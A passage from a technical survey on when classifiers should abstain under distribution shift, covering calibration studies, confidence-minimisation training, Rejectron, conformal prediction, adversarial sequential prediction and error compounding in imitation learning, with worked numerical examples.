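Removing information also makes a task harder. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos. The model received up to 18 frames from each video and stated its confidence in each answer. Ortiz then repeated the questions with 6 frames per video.

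The median confidence was 0.9 both times, and the mean fell only from 0.832 to 0.804. A second measure of confidence, computed from the probabilities the model assigned to the five answer letters, rose from 0.870 to 0.876. Ortiz concludes that confidence does not respond to how much evidence the model has.

The number of frames is a poor measure of evidence, because many questions about a video can be answered from a few frames. The error rate rose only from 23.6% to 27.4%, so a calibrated model's mean confidence should have fallen by about four points. The stated confidence fell by about three.

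Abstention also worked about as well with 6 frames as with all of them. At a confidence threshold of 0.71, the model answered 63.7% of the questions when it had all the frames, and 9.4% of those answers were wrong. With 6 frames it answered 53.7%, and 9.3% of those answers were wrong. In an example from Ortiz, the model was asked how a brown dog holds down a white one. It answered correctly with a confidence of 1.00, but with fewer frames it answered wrongly with a confidence of 0.70, so it would have abstained at the 0.71 threshold.

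Some of the detailed results suggest overconfidence. When the model received frames from only the first half of each video and answered with just a letter, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, while the confidence computed from the letter probabilities fell only from 0.871 to 0.861. On questions about what a video shows, rather than the order or causes of events, the model answered 81 out of 100 at the 0.71 threshold with either 18 or 6 frames, but got 75 right with 18 and 70 right with 6. These differences rest on few questions. The study gives stronger evidence that a large change in the input may do little harm than that confidence fails to fall when errors increase.

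### A change in proportions

Confidence can mislead even when every input is of a kind the model has handled before. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, studied models that sort users' requests by intent, such as checking a bank balance. Requests that fit none of the intents, called out-of-scope requests, made up 6.25% of the original data. The team set a confidence threshold so that at least 90% of the answers should be right, then raised the share of out-of-scope requests to 30%. Precision, the share of answers that are right, fell to 75.3%.

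For example, suppose a system answers 80% of ordinary requests and gets 95% of those answers right. It also answers 40% of out-of-scope requests and gets them all wrong. If 60 of 1,000 requests are out of scope, the system gives 776 answers and 92% are right. If 300 are out of scope, it gives 680 answers and 78% are right. Its confidence in any particular request and its threshold for answering are the same in both cases, but in the second case a larger share of the requests it answers are out of scope.

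Someone who knows the new proportions can fix this. Priye and colleagues resampled their labelled data to match the new share of out-of-scope requests and chose the threshold again. Precision rose to 93.5%, but coverage was only 45.5%, so the system abstained on more than half of the requests. With estimated proportions instead of the true ones, the new threshold was looser, giving 68.7% coverage and 86.7% precision, below the 90% target.

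A change in the link between inputs and answers is harder to repair. To simulate this, the team turned a fraction of the confident right answers into wrong ones and left the inputs alone. At 5%, the team restored precision to 91.3% using newly labelled examples, at a coverage of 51.7%. At 10%, no threshold passed the test for 90% precision, and the system abstained on everything. Such changes also take time to detect. A monitor that checked a sample of answers detected a 2.5% change within 2,000 probes in only 11.3% of cases.

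### Training on examples that should cause doubt

Ordinary training does not control how confident a model is on unfamiliar inputs, so an obvious remedy is to include some in training and teach the model to be unsure about them. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed this in 2018 under the name Outlier Exposure. As Choi and colleagues describe it, the method continues training an already trained network on two sets of data. On the original examples, the network still learns the right labels. On a second set of images, which the developers select to avoid overlap with the original data, it learns to give every label the same probability.

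The second collection in the image experiments was 80 Million Tiny Images, which its creators later withdrew because some of its categories were derogatory terms. The method requires someone to filter out anything that resembles the training data. Also, a general collection of pictures may not resemble the unfamiliar inputs the model will receive.

Choi and colleagues call their own version Data-Driven Confidence Minimization, or DCM. They first train the network with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Then they continue training on a sum of two losses:

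total loss = cross-entropy on labelled examples + λ × confidence loss on the uncertainty set

The uncertainty set contains inputs on which the model should be unsure. The number λ determines how much these inputs count, and it was 0.5 in the main experiments. The confidence loss for an input is the average of −ln p over all possible labels. With ten labels, this loss is lowest, at 2.30, when the network gives each label a probability of 0.10. It rises to 4.15 when the network gives 0.91 to one label and 0.01 to each of the others.

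Developers choose the uncertainty set according to the kind of mistake they fear. If new inputs will belong to familiar classes but the network may misclassify some of them, they run the trained network on a validation set, a labelled sample kept out of the first training. The images that the network misclassifies become the uncertainty set, and the rest join the ordinary training data. This requires no data from the new setting, but it assumes that future mistakes will resemble the current ones.

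If new inputs may belong to classes the model wasn't trained on, the uncertainty set consists of unlabelled examples from the setting where the model will be used. A clinic could use a few thousand of its own chest scans without having a doctor label them. Some would show healthy lungs or pneumonia, which were in the model's training classes, and others would show tuberculosis, which wasn't. The method lowers the model's confidence on all these scans.

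It seems that this should make the model unsure about pneumonia too. It does so only partly, because pneumonia scans also appear in the labelled training data, where the cross-entropy loss pulls confidence back up. Suppose there are ten classes and a familiar image that clearly shows a cat, and let s be the probability the network gives to "cat". Differentiating the two losses with respect to the network's score for "cat" shows that cross-entropy pulls s upwards with a strength of 1 − s, while the confidence loss pulls it down with a strength of 0.5 × (s − 0.10). The two balance when

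1 − s = 0.5 × (s − 0.10), which gives s = 1.05/1.5 = 0.70.

The network's best output for the familiar image is 0.70 for the correct class and 0.033 for each of the other nine. An unfamiliar image appears only in the uncertainty set, so nothing in training raises its confidence, and the network's best output is 0.10 for each class. Any threshold between 0.10 and 0.70 then separates the two images. In general, the best output for a class on a familiar input is (p + λ/K)/(1 + λ), where p is the true probability of that class and K is the number of classes.

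In this calculation, confidence on the cat falls from 1.00 to 0.70, although Choi and colleagues say that the two effects on familiar inputs cancel out. The calculation assumes that cats are as common in the uncertainty set as in the training data. If only half of the uncertainty set is familiar, the downward pull on each familiar image is half as strong, and confidence falls only to 0.82.

A network trained this way needs a different threshold. Suppose a clinic wants to be 90% sure before it accepts an answer, as Chow's rule might require. If it withheld every answer with an output below 0.90, it would withhold even those for the clearest familiar images. Under the formula, a true probability of 0.90 becomes an output of 0.95/1.5, so the right threshold in this ideal case is about 0.63.

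Choi and colleagues prove that the separation extends to new inputs close to those in the uncertainty set. The proof assumes that training succeeds almost completely, each image has only one right label, the network's output changes smoothly, and familiar and unfamiliar inputs lie far enough apart. The last condition is needed because, if a tuberculosis scan looks almost like a pneumonia scan, a smooth network cannot give one a confidence of 0.70 and the other 0.10.

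### What the training achieved

In 2023, Choi and colleagues tried DCM on the tumour task from *WILDS*, training on patches from three hospitals and testing on patches from the other two. When each network answered only the 90% of patches it was most confident about, DCM got 82.5% right and an ordinary network got 70.4%.

Most of this difference has little to do with abstention. When the networks answered every patch, DCM got 78.7% right and the ordinary network got 63.1%. (The ordinary network's figures at full and 90% coverage cannot both be exact, because withholding a tenth of the answers can raise accuracy from 63.1% to at most 70.1%.) Part of DCM's advantage came from also training on the validation images. An ordinary network with extra training on those images got 72.8% right on all patches and 75.4% at 90% coverage. Each figure is an average over three training runs, with a standard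 error of about four or five points for the ordinary networks and one point for DCM.

DCM's advantage was smaller or absent in other tests. On satellite photographs taken some years after the training images, DCM got 56.2% right at 90% coverage, compared with 55.2% for the ordinary network and 56.0% for the network with extra training. On new patches from the three familiar hospitals, the network with extra training did slightly better than DCM, scoring 99.7% to DCM's 98.6%.

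The results for new classes look much more impressive. The team trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and tested them on a mix of CIFAR-100 images and images from four other collections, such as photographs of house numbers. To catch 95% of the foreign images, an ordinary network had to reject 72.1% of the familiar ones too. Outlier Exposure lowered this to 59.4%, and DCM to 2.6%. But DCM had a large advantage because its uncertainty set contained unlabelled images from the same sources as the test images, whereas Outlier Exposure had only its general collection.

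DCM lowered accuracy as well as confidence. The ordinary network classified 73.9% of familiar CIFAR-100 images correctly, and the DCM network 71.2%. Outlier Exposure did not reduce accuracy, with 75.7% classified correctly. On CIFAR-10, an easier set with ten classes, accuracy fell from 94.7% to 93.6% with DCM.

In a harder test, 50 of the CIFAR-100 classes were familiar and the other 50 were new. DCM had to reject 67.3% of the familiar images to catch 95% of the new ones, hardly better than the 68.8% for an ordinary network. Accuracy on the familiar classes fell from 78.3% to 71.8%. In the same test on CIFAR-10, however, the share of familiar images rejected fell from 78.6% to 66.0%, while accuracy fell by about one point. The harder test is probably the better guide to medicine, because an unseen lung disease resembles the known ones more than a picture of a house number resembles a picture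 of a cat.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only inputs like those in the uncertainty set and that each new setting needs its own round of training. A clinic can collect unlabelled scans before it starts to use a model. The makers of a self-driving car can collect recordings from a new city, but these will not include objects that nobody has yet seen on a road, and the theory does not ensure that the network will be unsure about them.

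### Scoring answers without retraining

A developer can also leave the network as it is and change the score that decides when to abstain. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, start from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from the 1930s about choosing between two hypotheses. Here the hypotheses are that the classifier's answer is right and that it is wrong. The lemma implies that the best score for an input is a likelihood ratio:

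(how common such an input is among those the classifier gets right) / (how common it is among those it gets wrong)

Among rules that withhold the same share of right answers, a threshold on this ratio lets through the fewest wrong ones. Suppose a classifier gets 800 images right and 200 wrong, and one kind of image makes up 40 of the right answers and 30 of the wrong ones. That is 5% of the right answers and 15% of the wrong ones, so the ratio is one third. The classifier is right on 40 of those 70 images, or 57%. Accuracy is always higher on kinds of image with a higher ratio, so the ratio ranks inputs exactly as a perfectly calibrated confidence would. Estimating the ratio separately is useful because a real network's confidence may be badly calibrated.

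Nobody knows the true ratio, so Heng and Soh estimate it from distances. They store the network's internal representations of the training images in two groups, one for images it classified correctly and one for images it got wrong. A new image gets a high score if it is much closer to its neighbours in the first group than to those in the second. An image far from both groups has similar distances to them, so it gets a middling score, below a typical familiar image but above one that closely resembles earlier mistakes.

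One test used the image classifier CLIP on the ImageNet photographs and six altered or more difficult versions of them, including sketches and corrupted images. With ordinary confidence, the average area under the risk–coverage curve was 0.084. The best new method, which adds the distance score to the gap between the network's top two scores, reduced it to 0.050. The gap alone, which other researchers had proposed earlier, gave 0.057, so the likelihood ratio accounts for a small part of the improvement. For product reviews, a text task, the area fell only from 0.139 to 0.136.

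This method leaves the classifier unchanged, so unlike DCM it does not reduce the classifier's accuracy. But it has a similar weakness, because the stored right and wrong answers come from familiar data. If cloud or a new scanner causes a kind of mistake that never occurred in training, the stored wrong answers include nothing like it, and the lemma no longer ensures that the score is the best.

### Stricter thresholds for unfamiliar inputs

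*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, October 2026) combines a learned score with a stricter threshold for unfamiliar inputs. The system is for language models that pick one option from a list, such as the right department for a customer's message. A small statistical model estimates the risk of error from signs of uncertainty, such as the gap between the two most likely options. For the smallest language model, the system also checks whether the answer changes when the options appear in a different order.

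The risk model needs examples of shift to learn from, much as DCM needs an uncertainty set. The team used two tasks that were not in the tests, answering science questions and classifying emotions. They deliberately did not give the risk model the distance between an input and the familiar data. On some tasks, the predictor usually got distant inputs wrong, but other distant inputs were easy, and it gave confident wrong answers to some questions that looked familiar. The system uses distance only to choose between two thresholds. The stricter one applies to any input that matches no known kind of data, and to every input after an alarm that the data have changed.

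The aim was to keep the error rate among answers below 10%. In 27 tests on shifted data, the error rate exceeded that limit 3 to 5 times (11–19% of tests) with a learned risk score and a tested threshold. It exceeded the limit 5 to 15 times when the score was the probability of the top option, with the threshold chosen in the same way. The learned score was clearly better, but Saeed and colleagues note that no guarantee is possible for shifts the system has not seen before. Choosing the threshold by distance made little difference, so the benefit came mostly from the score and the data used to set the threshold.

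An alarm based on the model's answers was more useful. It compares how often the model has picked each option in the last 50 decisions with how often it normally does. This detected 95–99% of the changes in class proportions that alarms based on confidence or on the model's internal representations had missed. Such an alarm could help with the problem that Priye and colleagues found, because an operator who notices the new proportions sooner can change the threshold sooner.

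A stricter threshold can reduce missed precision targets, but it also reduces coverage, sometimes drastically. Priye and colleagues measured how much four systems could answer on unshifted data when a limited labelled sample had to show precision of at least 70%, 80% or 90%.

| System | Accuracy on all cases | Coverage at 70% | Coverage at 80% | Coverage at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model choosing software functions | 83% | 100% | 79% | 17% |
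| Filter for abusive comments | 89% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Classifier of skin lesions | 86% | 100% | 100% | 52% |
| Film recommendations | 76% | 100% | 65% | 32% |

The comment filter is nearly accurate enough to meet the strictest target without abstaining, so it would have to abstain on very few cases. The language model gets 83% of its cases right but would have to abstain on 83% of them to meet that target. For such a system, a stricter threshold on every unfamiliar input would leave the fallback to handle most cases.

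Retraining on labelled examples from the new setting can restore some of the lost coverage, and Saeed and colleagues applied caution to this step too. Their system keeps an update only if it improves accuracy on held-out new data and lowers accuracy on older kinds of data by no more than five points. With the smallest language model, the system reached 70.5% accuracy, higher than any other retraining method they tried. With a model about seven times as large, the rule was too cautious, and the system scored 0.4 to 1.4 points below methods without this check.

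## What abstention can guarantee when the shift is arbitrary

None of these training methods and thresholds has a guarantee for a kind of shift that nobody anticipated. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) proved that a guarantee is possible even if an adversary chooses the new inputs, provided the model can abstain and sees those inputs, unlabeled, before deciding which ones to answer. The proof assumes that the right answer for a given input never changes, so it covers covariate shift but not concept shift.

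### Learning an interval

Suppose a blood value is healthy inside some range and unhealthy outside it, and a learner has to find the range from examples. Patients with values of 4, 5 and 6 were healthy, and patients with values of 2 and 9 were not. The range begins somewhere between 2 and 4, so the training data don't show whether 3 is healthy. If every new patient has a value of 3, a learner that must answer "healthy" or "unhealthy" could be wrong about all of them. If it guessed by tossing a coin, it would be wrong about half the time. More training data would narrow the gap, but an adversary could still choose every new input from the gap that remained.

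A learner that can abstain avoids all errors here by abstaining on values between 2 and 4 and between 6 and 9. But suppose the training data consist of 1,000 unhealthy patients and no healthy ones. A narrow healthy range could lie in any gap between neighbouring values, so the label of every value missing from the training data is uncertain. A learner that abstained whenever the label was uncertain would abstain on almost every new patient, even if the new patients came from the same population as the training patients.

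The learner can solve this problem if it sees the new values before answering. It counts how many fall in each gap, rejects those in any gap with more than, say, 10, and answers "unhealthy" for the rest. A healthy range that contains none of the training values must lie inside a single gap, so the learner makes at most 10 errors wherever the new patients come from. If 1,000 new patients come from the old population, on average fewer than one of the 1,001 gaps will hold more than 10 of them, and the learner will reject about six patients.

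Extending this to other problems requires two terms. A learner chooses from a class of functions, such as all possible ranges, and its version space is the set of functions in the class that fit every training label. The VC dimension, written d, measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Cut-offs, with "yes" above and "no" below, have a VC dimension of 1 because none can label the lower of two values "yes" and the higher "no". Ranges have a VC dimension of 2 because none can include the outer two of three values and leave out the middle one.

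### Rejectron

One of the two rates that Goldwasser and colleagues limit is the error rate, which is the share of all new inputs, including rejected ones, that the model answers wrongly. A model that answers one input in 100 and gets it wrong has an error rate of 1% but a selective risk of 100%, because selective risk counts only the inputs the model answers.

The false-rejection rate is the share of inputs from the training distribution that the model rejects. The rejection rate on new inputs exceeds it by at most the total variation distance between the training and new distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If 30% of new patients have an unseen disease and the rest are like patients from the training distribution, the distance is at most 0.3, so a model with a false-rejection rate of 2% will reject at most 32% of the new patients. No useful limit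 holds for every shift, because a model should reject all new inputs if none resembles its training data.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows.

1. Train a classifier h that fits all the training labels.
2. Among the other classifiers in the class that fit all the training labels, find the one that disagrees with h on the most new inputs, leaving out those already rejected.
3. If the two disagree on more than a share ε of the new inputs, reject every input on which they disagree and return to step 2. Otherwise stop, and use h to answer the rest.

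In the blood example with no healthy patients, h answers "unhealthy" everywhere, and step 2 finds a range that fills the most crowded gap.

The true function also fits the training labels, so it is one of the candidates in step 2. When Rejectron stops, no candidate disagrees with h on more than a fraction ε of the new inputs, so h is wrong on at most that fraction. Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the new inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. Rejectron never rejects a training input, because all the candidates agree on those. With enough training data, it will also rarely reject fresh inputs from the same distribution.

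Ordinary training can carry out step 2. The developer builds a dataset with many copies of each training example and one copy of each remaining new input, labeling each new input with the opposite of h's answer. The classifier that makes the fewest errors on this dataset agrees with h on the training examples and disagrees with it on as many new inputs as possible.

Examining cases together can catch a problem that single cases don't reveal. Goldwasser and colleagues mention lung scans of patients with COVID-19, which might each look normal but together form a suspicious cluster. A clinic that must answer at once could run the check later and still benefit from recognising the new disease.

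With n labelled training inputs and n unlabelled new ones, the false-rejection rate is at most ε\* and the error rate at most 2ε\*, with probability at least 1 − δ, where

ε\* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

For a range (d = 2) and 10,000 inputs of each kind, the guarantee is at most 26% errors and 13% false rejections, with 95% certainty. With a million inputs of each kind, the limits fall to 3.1% and 1.5%. These limits cover the worst possible case, so actual results may be much better.

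The limits shrink in proportion to √(d/n), which is slower than the d/n rate for an ordinary learner's error without shift. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reaching a limit of 1% with d = 1 therefore takes 10,000 training examples instead of 100. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm that has to limit both measures can avoid this slower rate for every class.

They also ran a small experiment with handwritten letters. Half of the new inputs were ordinary letters, and half were near-copies of a few letters that a classifier had misread. A simple version of their method trained a second classifier to tell new inputs from training inputs and rejected those that were clearly new. At a suitable threshold, it had low rates of both error and false rejection. They compared it with SelectiveNet, a 2019 abstaining network that decides what to reject without seeing the new inputs as a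 group. SelectiveNet's error rate was 76.8%, which must refer to the near-copies alone, because it got almost no ordinary letters wrong. When capital letters replaced the near-copies, its error rate was only 0.8%, so seeing the new inputs mattered most against a deliberate attack.

### A price per abstention

In *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, Kalai and Kanade (2021) use the losses from Chow's rule, which are 1 for an error and c for an abstention. For each possible set of abstentions, they find the highest total loss that could result if any function in the version space might be the true one. They then choose the set that minimizes this worst-case loss. The calculation uses only the training data, the new inputs and c, so it requires no guess about the shift.

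In the earlier example of 1,000 unhealthy patients, with c = 0.1, suppose no gap holds more than one new patient. Answering for everyone then risks a single error, while abstaining on 1,000 new patients would count as much as 100 errors. If 300 new patients fall in one gap, answering for them risks 300 errors, while abstaining on them counts as much as 30 errors.

Kalai and Kanade prove that the average cost per input is at most

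c × (total variation distance) + 2d log₂(3n)/n.

With c = 0.1, a distance of 0.3, d = 2 and n = 10,000, the bound is 0.030 + 0.006 = 0.036. The first term is about the loss of a learner that was told which inputs were of a new kind and abstained on exactly those. The second term shrinks at the faster rate, d/n, which is possible because Kalai and Kanade bound one total loss instead of two separate rates.

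The distance can overstate the problem. If training values are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and new values evenly from 0 to 5, the distance is 0.5, even though the training data represent every new value well. For this case, Kalai and Kanade give a tighter bound that drops the first term and doubles the second.

### Rejecting a whole test set

A hospital may only need to know whether it can use a model on its patients at all. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) studies algorithms that either reject the whole set of new inputs or accept it and supply a classifier. If the algorithm accepts, the classifier must have a low error rate on the new inputs. The algorithm must accept with high probability when the new inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs. It may also accept a shifted set if the classifier's error rate on that set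 is still low.

One method computes the averages of the input features, and of products of a few features, and compares them between the training inputs and the new inputs. If any average differs too much, the method rejects the whole set of new inputs. It runs reasonably fast for some simple classes of predictors, such as small decision trees, but the proofs assume that the training inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as the bell curve, and medical images do not follow one.

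Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that an efficient algorithm for rejecting whole sets gives an efficient algorithm for rejecting single inputs, and vice versa, even though rejecting a whole set seems much cruder. The result requires no assumptions about the training distribution. When a whole-set algorithm rejects, its response provides weak evidence about how the new inputs differ from the training inputs. They run the algorithm on smaller and smaller regions to separate those where it accepts from those that contain almost only new inputs, and reject the latter. In the remaining regions, new inputs are so rare that errors hardly matter.

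### A stream with inserted inputs

A predictor in a clinic or a car often has to respond to each input as it arrives, without waiting for a batch. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, consider a stream of T inputs. Ordinary inputs come at random from a fixed distribution, and an adversary may insert any number of others. The learner answers or abstains, then sees the true label, which the adversary cannot falsify. The learner never finds out which inputs the adversary inserted. It is penalized as follows.

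| Input | Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Inserted | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Abstaining on an inserted input is free because it is the right response.

Without abstention, an adversary can force endless mistakes even when the learner only has to find a cut-off between 0 and 1. The adversary presents 0.5, then the midpoint of whichever half still contains the cut-off, and so on. Some cut-off always fits every earlier label and makes the learner's latest answer wrong. The Littlestone dimension of a class is the number of mistakes an adversary can force in this way. For cut-offs it is infinite, although their VC dimension is 1.

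When a learner can abstain, the result depends heavily on whether it knows the distribution of ordinary inputs. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives the best method for a learner that does. For a cut-off and a stream of 10,000 inputs, the learner tracks 1 + 10,000p, where p is the probability that an ordinary input falls where its label is still uncertain. This quantity is at most 10,001 at the start and never less than 1.

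An input in the uncertain gap splits it in two, and the true label shows which part contains the cut-off. The learner gives the answer that would leave the smaller part if wrong, provided that such a mistake would reduce the tracked number by at least a quarter. The learner can make at most 32 such mistakes. If neither answer qualifies, the learner abstains, which is possible only when p is below 1 in 10,000. An ordinary input is so unlikely to fall in such a small gap that the learner makes less than one needless abstention on average. For a general class, the limits are about 32d mistakes and an average of two needless abstentions.

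A learner that does not know the distribution has to infer it from a stream that the adversary has contaminated. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) proves that such a learner's total of mistakes and needless abstentions must grow at least as fast as √T, even when d = 1. An example with 10,000 inputs, split into 100 blocks of 100, illustrates the argument. In each block, the inputs come from a new set of 100 options, exactly one of which has the label "yes". One block, chosen at random, is ordinary, and the adversary inserted the rest. Until the "yes" option appears, answering "no" has about a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong. Abstaining has a 1 in 100 chance of falling in the ordinary block, where it is needless. Either choice adds about 0.01 per input to the expected total. In about 37% of blocks the "yes" option never appears, so the expected total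 is on the order of 100, or √10,000.

In February 2026, Yu and Blanchard's *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* gave the first guarantee for every class with a finite VC dimension when the distribution is unknown. Both mistakes and needless abstentions grew roughly as T^(3/4), or about 1,000 of each for T = 10,000. In November, Blanchard and colleagues showed that a learner can choose any α with 0 ≤ α < 1 and make about T^α mistakes and d·T^(1−α) needless abstentions. They also proved that no learner can improve on this trade-off for every class, except by a constant factor. For T = 10,000 and d = 1, ignoring constants, α = 1/2 gives about 100 mistakes and 100 needless abstentions, while α = 1/4 gives about 10 mistakes and 1,000 needless abstentions.

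| α | Mistakes | Needless abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1/2 | 100 | 100 |
| 3/4 | 1,000 | 10 |

If a mistake is 100 times as bad as a needless abstention, α = 1/4 is the best choice. Its total harm equals that of 2,000 needless abstentions, compared with 10,100 for α = 1/2.

These are growth rates, and the constants matter at this length. For α = 1/2, the proved limit is about 650 mistakes instead of 100, while the lower bound on mistakes and needless abstentions together is only about 0.1. The theorem is more informative about longer streams. With the same α, a stream 100 times as long should lead to about ten times as many mistakes and needless abstentions.

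The result assumes the adversary plans all the insertions in advance. If the adversary can react to the learner, Blanchard and colleagues give similar guarantees only for some classes, with extra factors. For linear classifiers these include (log T)⁵, which is about 66,000 for T = 10,000, so the limit on needless abstentions exceeds the length of the stream. However, the main trade-off still holds, up to constants, when the learner does not see the true label after abstaining, as when a clinic refers a patient elsewhere and never hears the diagnosis.

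The unpenalized abstentions are harder to accept in practice. If an attacker inserts 5,000 strange scans and the model refers them all, its score does not drop, but the radiologists have 5,000 more scans to read.

All these guarantees assume that an input's label does not depend on the learner's earlier answers, but *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends Rejectron's idea to sequences of actions.

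### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which dates from the 2000s, instead outputs a set of possible answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A set with one answer is an ordinary prediction, and a set with several works like a partial abstention.

Suppose a developer has a trained classifier and 99 labelled examples held out from training. Each example's score is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the right answer. The developer takes the 90th smallest score. If it is 0.85, the prediction set for a new input contains every answer to which the classifier gives a probability of at least 0.15.

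This works if the new case and the 99 examples are exchangeable, meaning every order of the 100 cases is equally likely. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The argument doesn't depend on the class of functions, the noise in the labels or the quality of the classifier, though a poor classifier produces large sets. The right answer has to be on the classifier's list, because the set can never contain an unseen disease.

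The 90% target is also an average over the population. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that has memorised 90% of the population and fails on everyone else. Its prediction sets can meet the target by always including the right answer for the people it has memorised, even if they never include it for the rest.

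Exchangeability fails when the distribution shifts. Kasa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Conformal Prediction to Distribution Shifts Without Labels*, point out that no guarantee is then possible without some limit on the shift or further information. If only the inputs have shifted, a developer can give more weight to examples that resemble the new ones, but estimating how much more common each kind of input has become is difficult. If someone supplies the true label after every prediction, the developer can keep adjusting the threshold so that the prediction sets contain the right answer at the target rate in the long run under any shift, but few clinics get a confirmed diagnosis that quickly.

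A small shift does limited damage, because the share of prediction sets that contain the right answer falls by at most the total variation distance between the old and new data. With a 90% target and a distance of 0.15, at least 75% of sets still contain the right answer. *C-GRPO* (2026) reports results well above this kind of lower limit for a language model calibrated on school mathematics and tested on much harder science questions. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) also derives guarantees for limited shifts, and its method recovers some of the lost reliability by producing larger sets.

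Under a larger shift, prediction sets can contain the right answer far less often than promised. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, trained models for eight supply-chain tasks on data from before February 2020, set thresholds on data from February to July so that 90% of sets would contain the right answer, and tested them on later data. That share fell by 0.1 percentage points on one task and by more than 70 points on three others. Standard shift detectors raised an alarm for all eight tasks, and their readings were almost no help in predicting which ones would fail. Heavy reliance on a single input feature was a better warning sign, although eight tasks from one dataset are weak evidence for a general rule.

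Fresh labels from the new population restore the average guarantee. Zhou and colleagues use some of these labels to train a second model that predicts when the old model is wrong, and the rest to set the threshold. The prediction sets can then be larger for patients on whom the old model is unreliable.

### Noise, the choice of class and computing time

Rejectron allows any shift in the inputs, but it assumes clean labels and a known class of functions, and medical data rarely satisfy these assumptions. Conformal prediction works without either assumption, but only if the shift is limited.

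In the blood example, a single unhealthy patient recorded as healthy could rule out the true range as a candidate in step 2, and the guarantee would then fail. Rejectron can allow for some noise by giving the training labels less weight. But suppose the best function in the class is wrong on a share η of both the training inputs and the new ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can then guarantee that the error rate and the false-rejection rate are both below √(η/8), which is 5% when η is 2%. Pathologists sometimes disagree about the same slide, so a limit of this kind would apply to a tumour detector.

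The class also has to contain the true function, and nobody knows which functions describe a tumour. A developer could choose a very flexible class, such as large neural networks. But some network that fits the training data would disagree with h on almost any group of new inputs, so Rejectron would reject nearly everything. The bounds would also become useless, because the VC dimension of a network is usually at least on the order of its number of weights. With a million weights, an error limit of 1% would require about 10 billion labelled examples, ignoring constants.

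Step 2 of Rejectron also assumes that the developer can find the classifier with the fewest errors on a dataset. This is NP-hard even for some simple classes of classifiers, so no fast method is likely to exist. Ordinary training usually finds a good classifier, but if it misses the one that disagrees most with h, Rejectron may stop too early and answer inputs it should have rejected. Kalai and Kanade avoid this problem for linear regression with a method that provably runs in a reasonable time.

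Blanchard and colleagues' learner is also hard to compute when the distribution is unknown. It sums weights over groups of up to d earlier inputs. With d = 10 and 10,000 inputs, there are more than 10³³ such groups, too many to sum directly.

The 2026 equivalence result implies that rejecting whole test sets is no easier in general. Even for classifiers with a flat boundary, a fast algorithm that worked for every training distribution would solve a long-standing open problem in learning theory. Klivans, Patel and colleagues showed that a fast algorithm does exist for flat boundaries if the learner can request labels for inputs of its choice before it sees the new inputs. In a clinic, doctors would have to diagnose whichever cases the algorithm selected.

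## How early mistakes compound in a sequence of decisions

A car's steering affects what its camera records next, so one mistake can lead to an unfamiliar view and then to another mistake. Researchers disagree about how fast such errors grow. In some settings the harm can grow with the square of the number of decisions, or even exponentially, while in others it hardly depends on that number.

### Copying a driver

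If a driving policy makes five decisions a second, a 20-second drive contains 100 decisions, so its horizon T is 100. In imitation learning, a policy learns from demonstrations, which are recordings of an expert. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, treats each moment of a recording as a labelled example, with the camera image as the input and the expert's steering as the correct output.

Recordings of a careful driver seldom show how to get back from the edge of the lane, because the driver seldom strays there. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, demonstrated the problem in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. They recorded a human player's laps and trained a simple policy to compute the steering from the colours of a shrunken screen image. The kart kept falling off,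 and recording more laps did not help, because the laps were all similar and did not show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., policies trained to imitate an expert often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from further back, so no demonstration showed how to get over an obstacle from right beside it.

### The T²ε bound

Suppose a policy imitates an expert over T steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1, and picks the wrong action in a share ε of the situations the expert meets. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that the policy's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

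Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short version of the argument. The probability that the first error comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). In the worst case the policy is lost from then on and pays the full cost of 1 at each of the T − t + 1 steps that remain. The expected extra cost is then

Tε + (T − 1)ε(1 − ε) + … + ε(1 − ε)^(T−1),

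which is always below T²ε. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000, it comes to 0.5 for 100 steps and 2.0 for 200 steps. Doubling the horizon quadruples the cost because the policy has twice as many chances to slip, and each slip spoils twice as many steps on average. If each error spoiled only its own step, the cost would be 0.01 for 100 steps and 0.02 for 200.

Some sequences are more forgiving, because a later slip can undo an earlier one. Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen, in which a model predicts a sequence one item at a time and uses its own previous prediction as an input. The expected number of mistakes is

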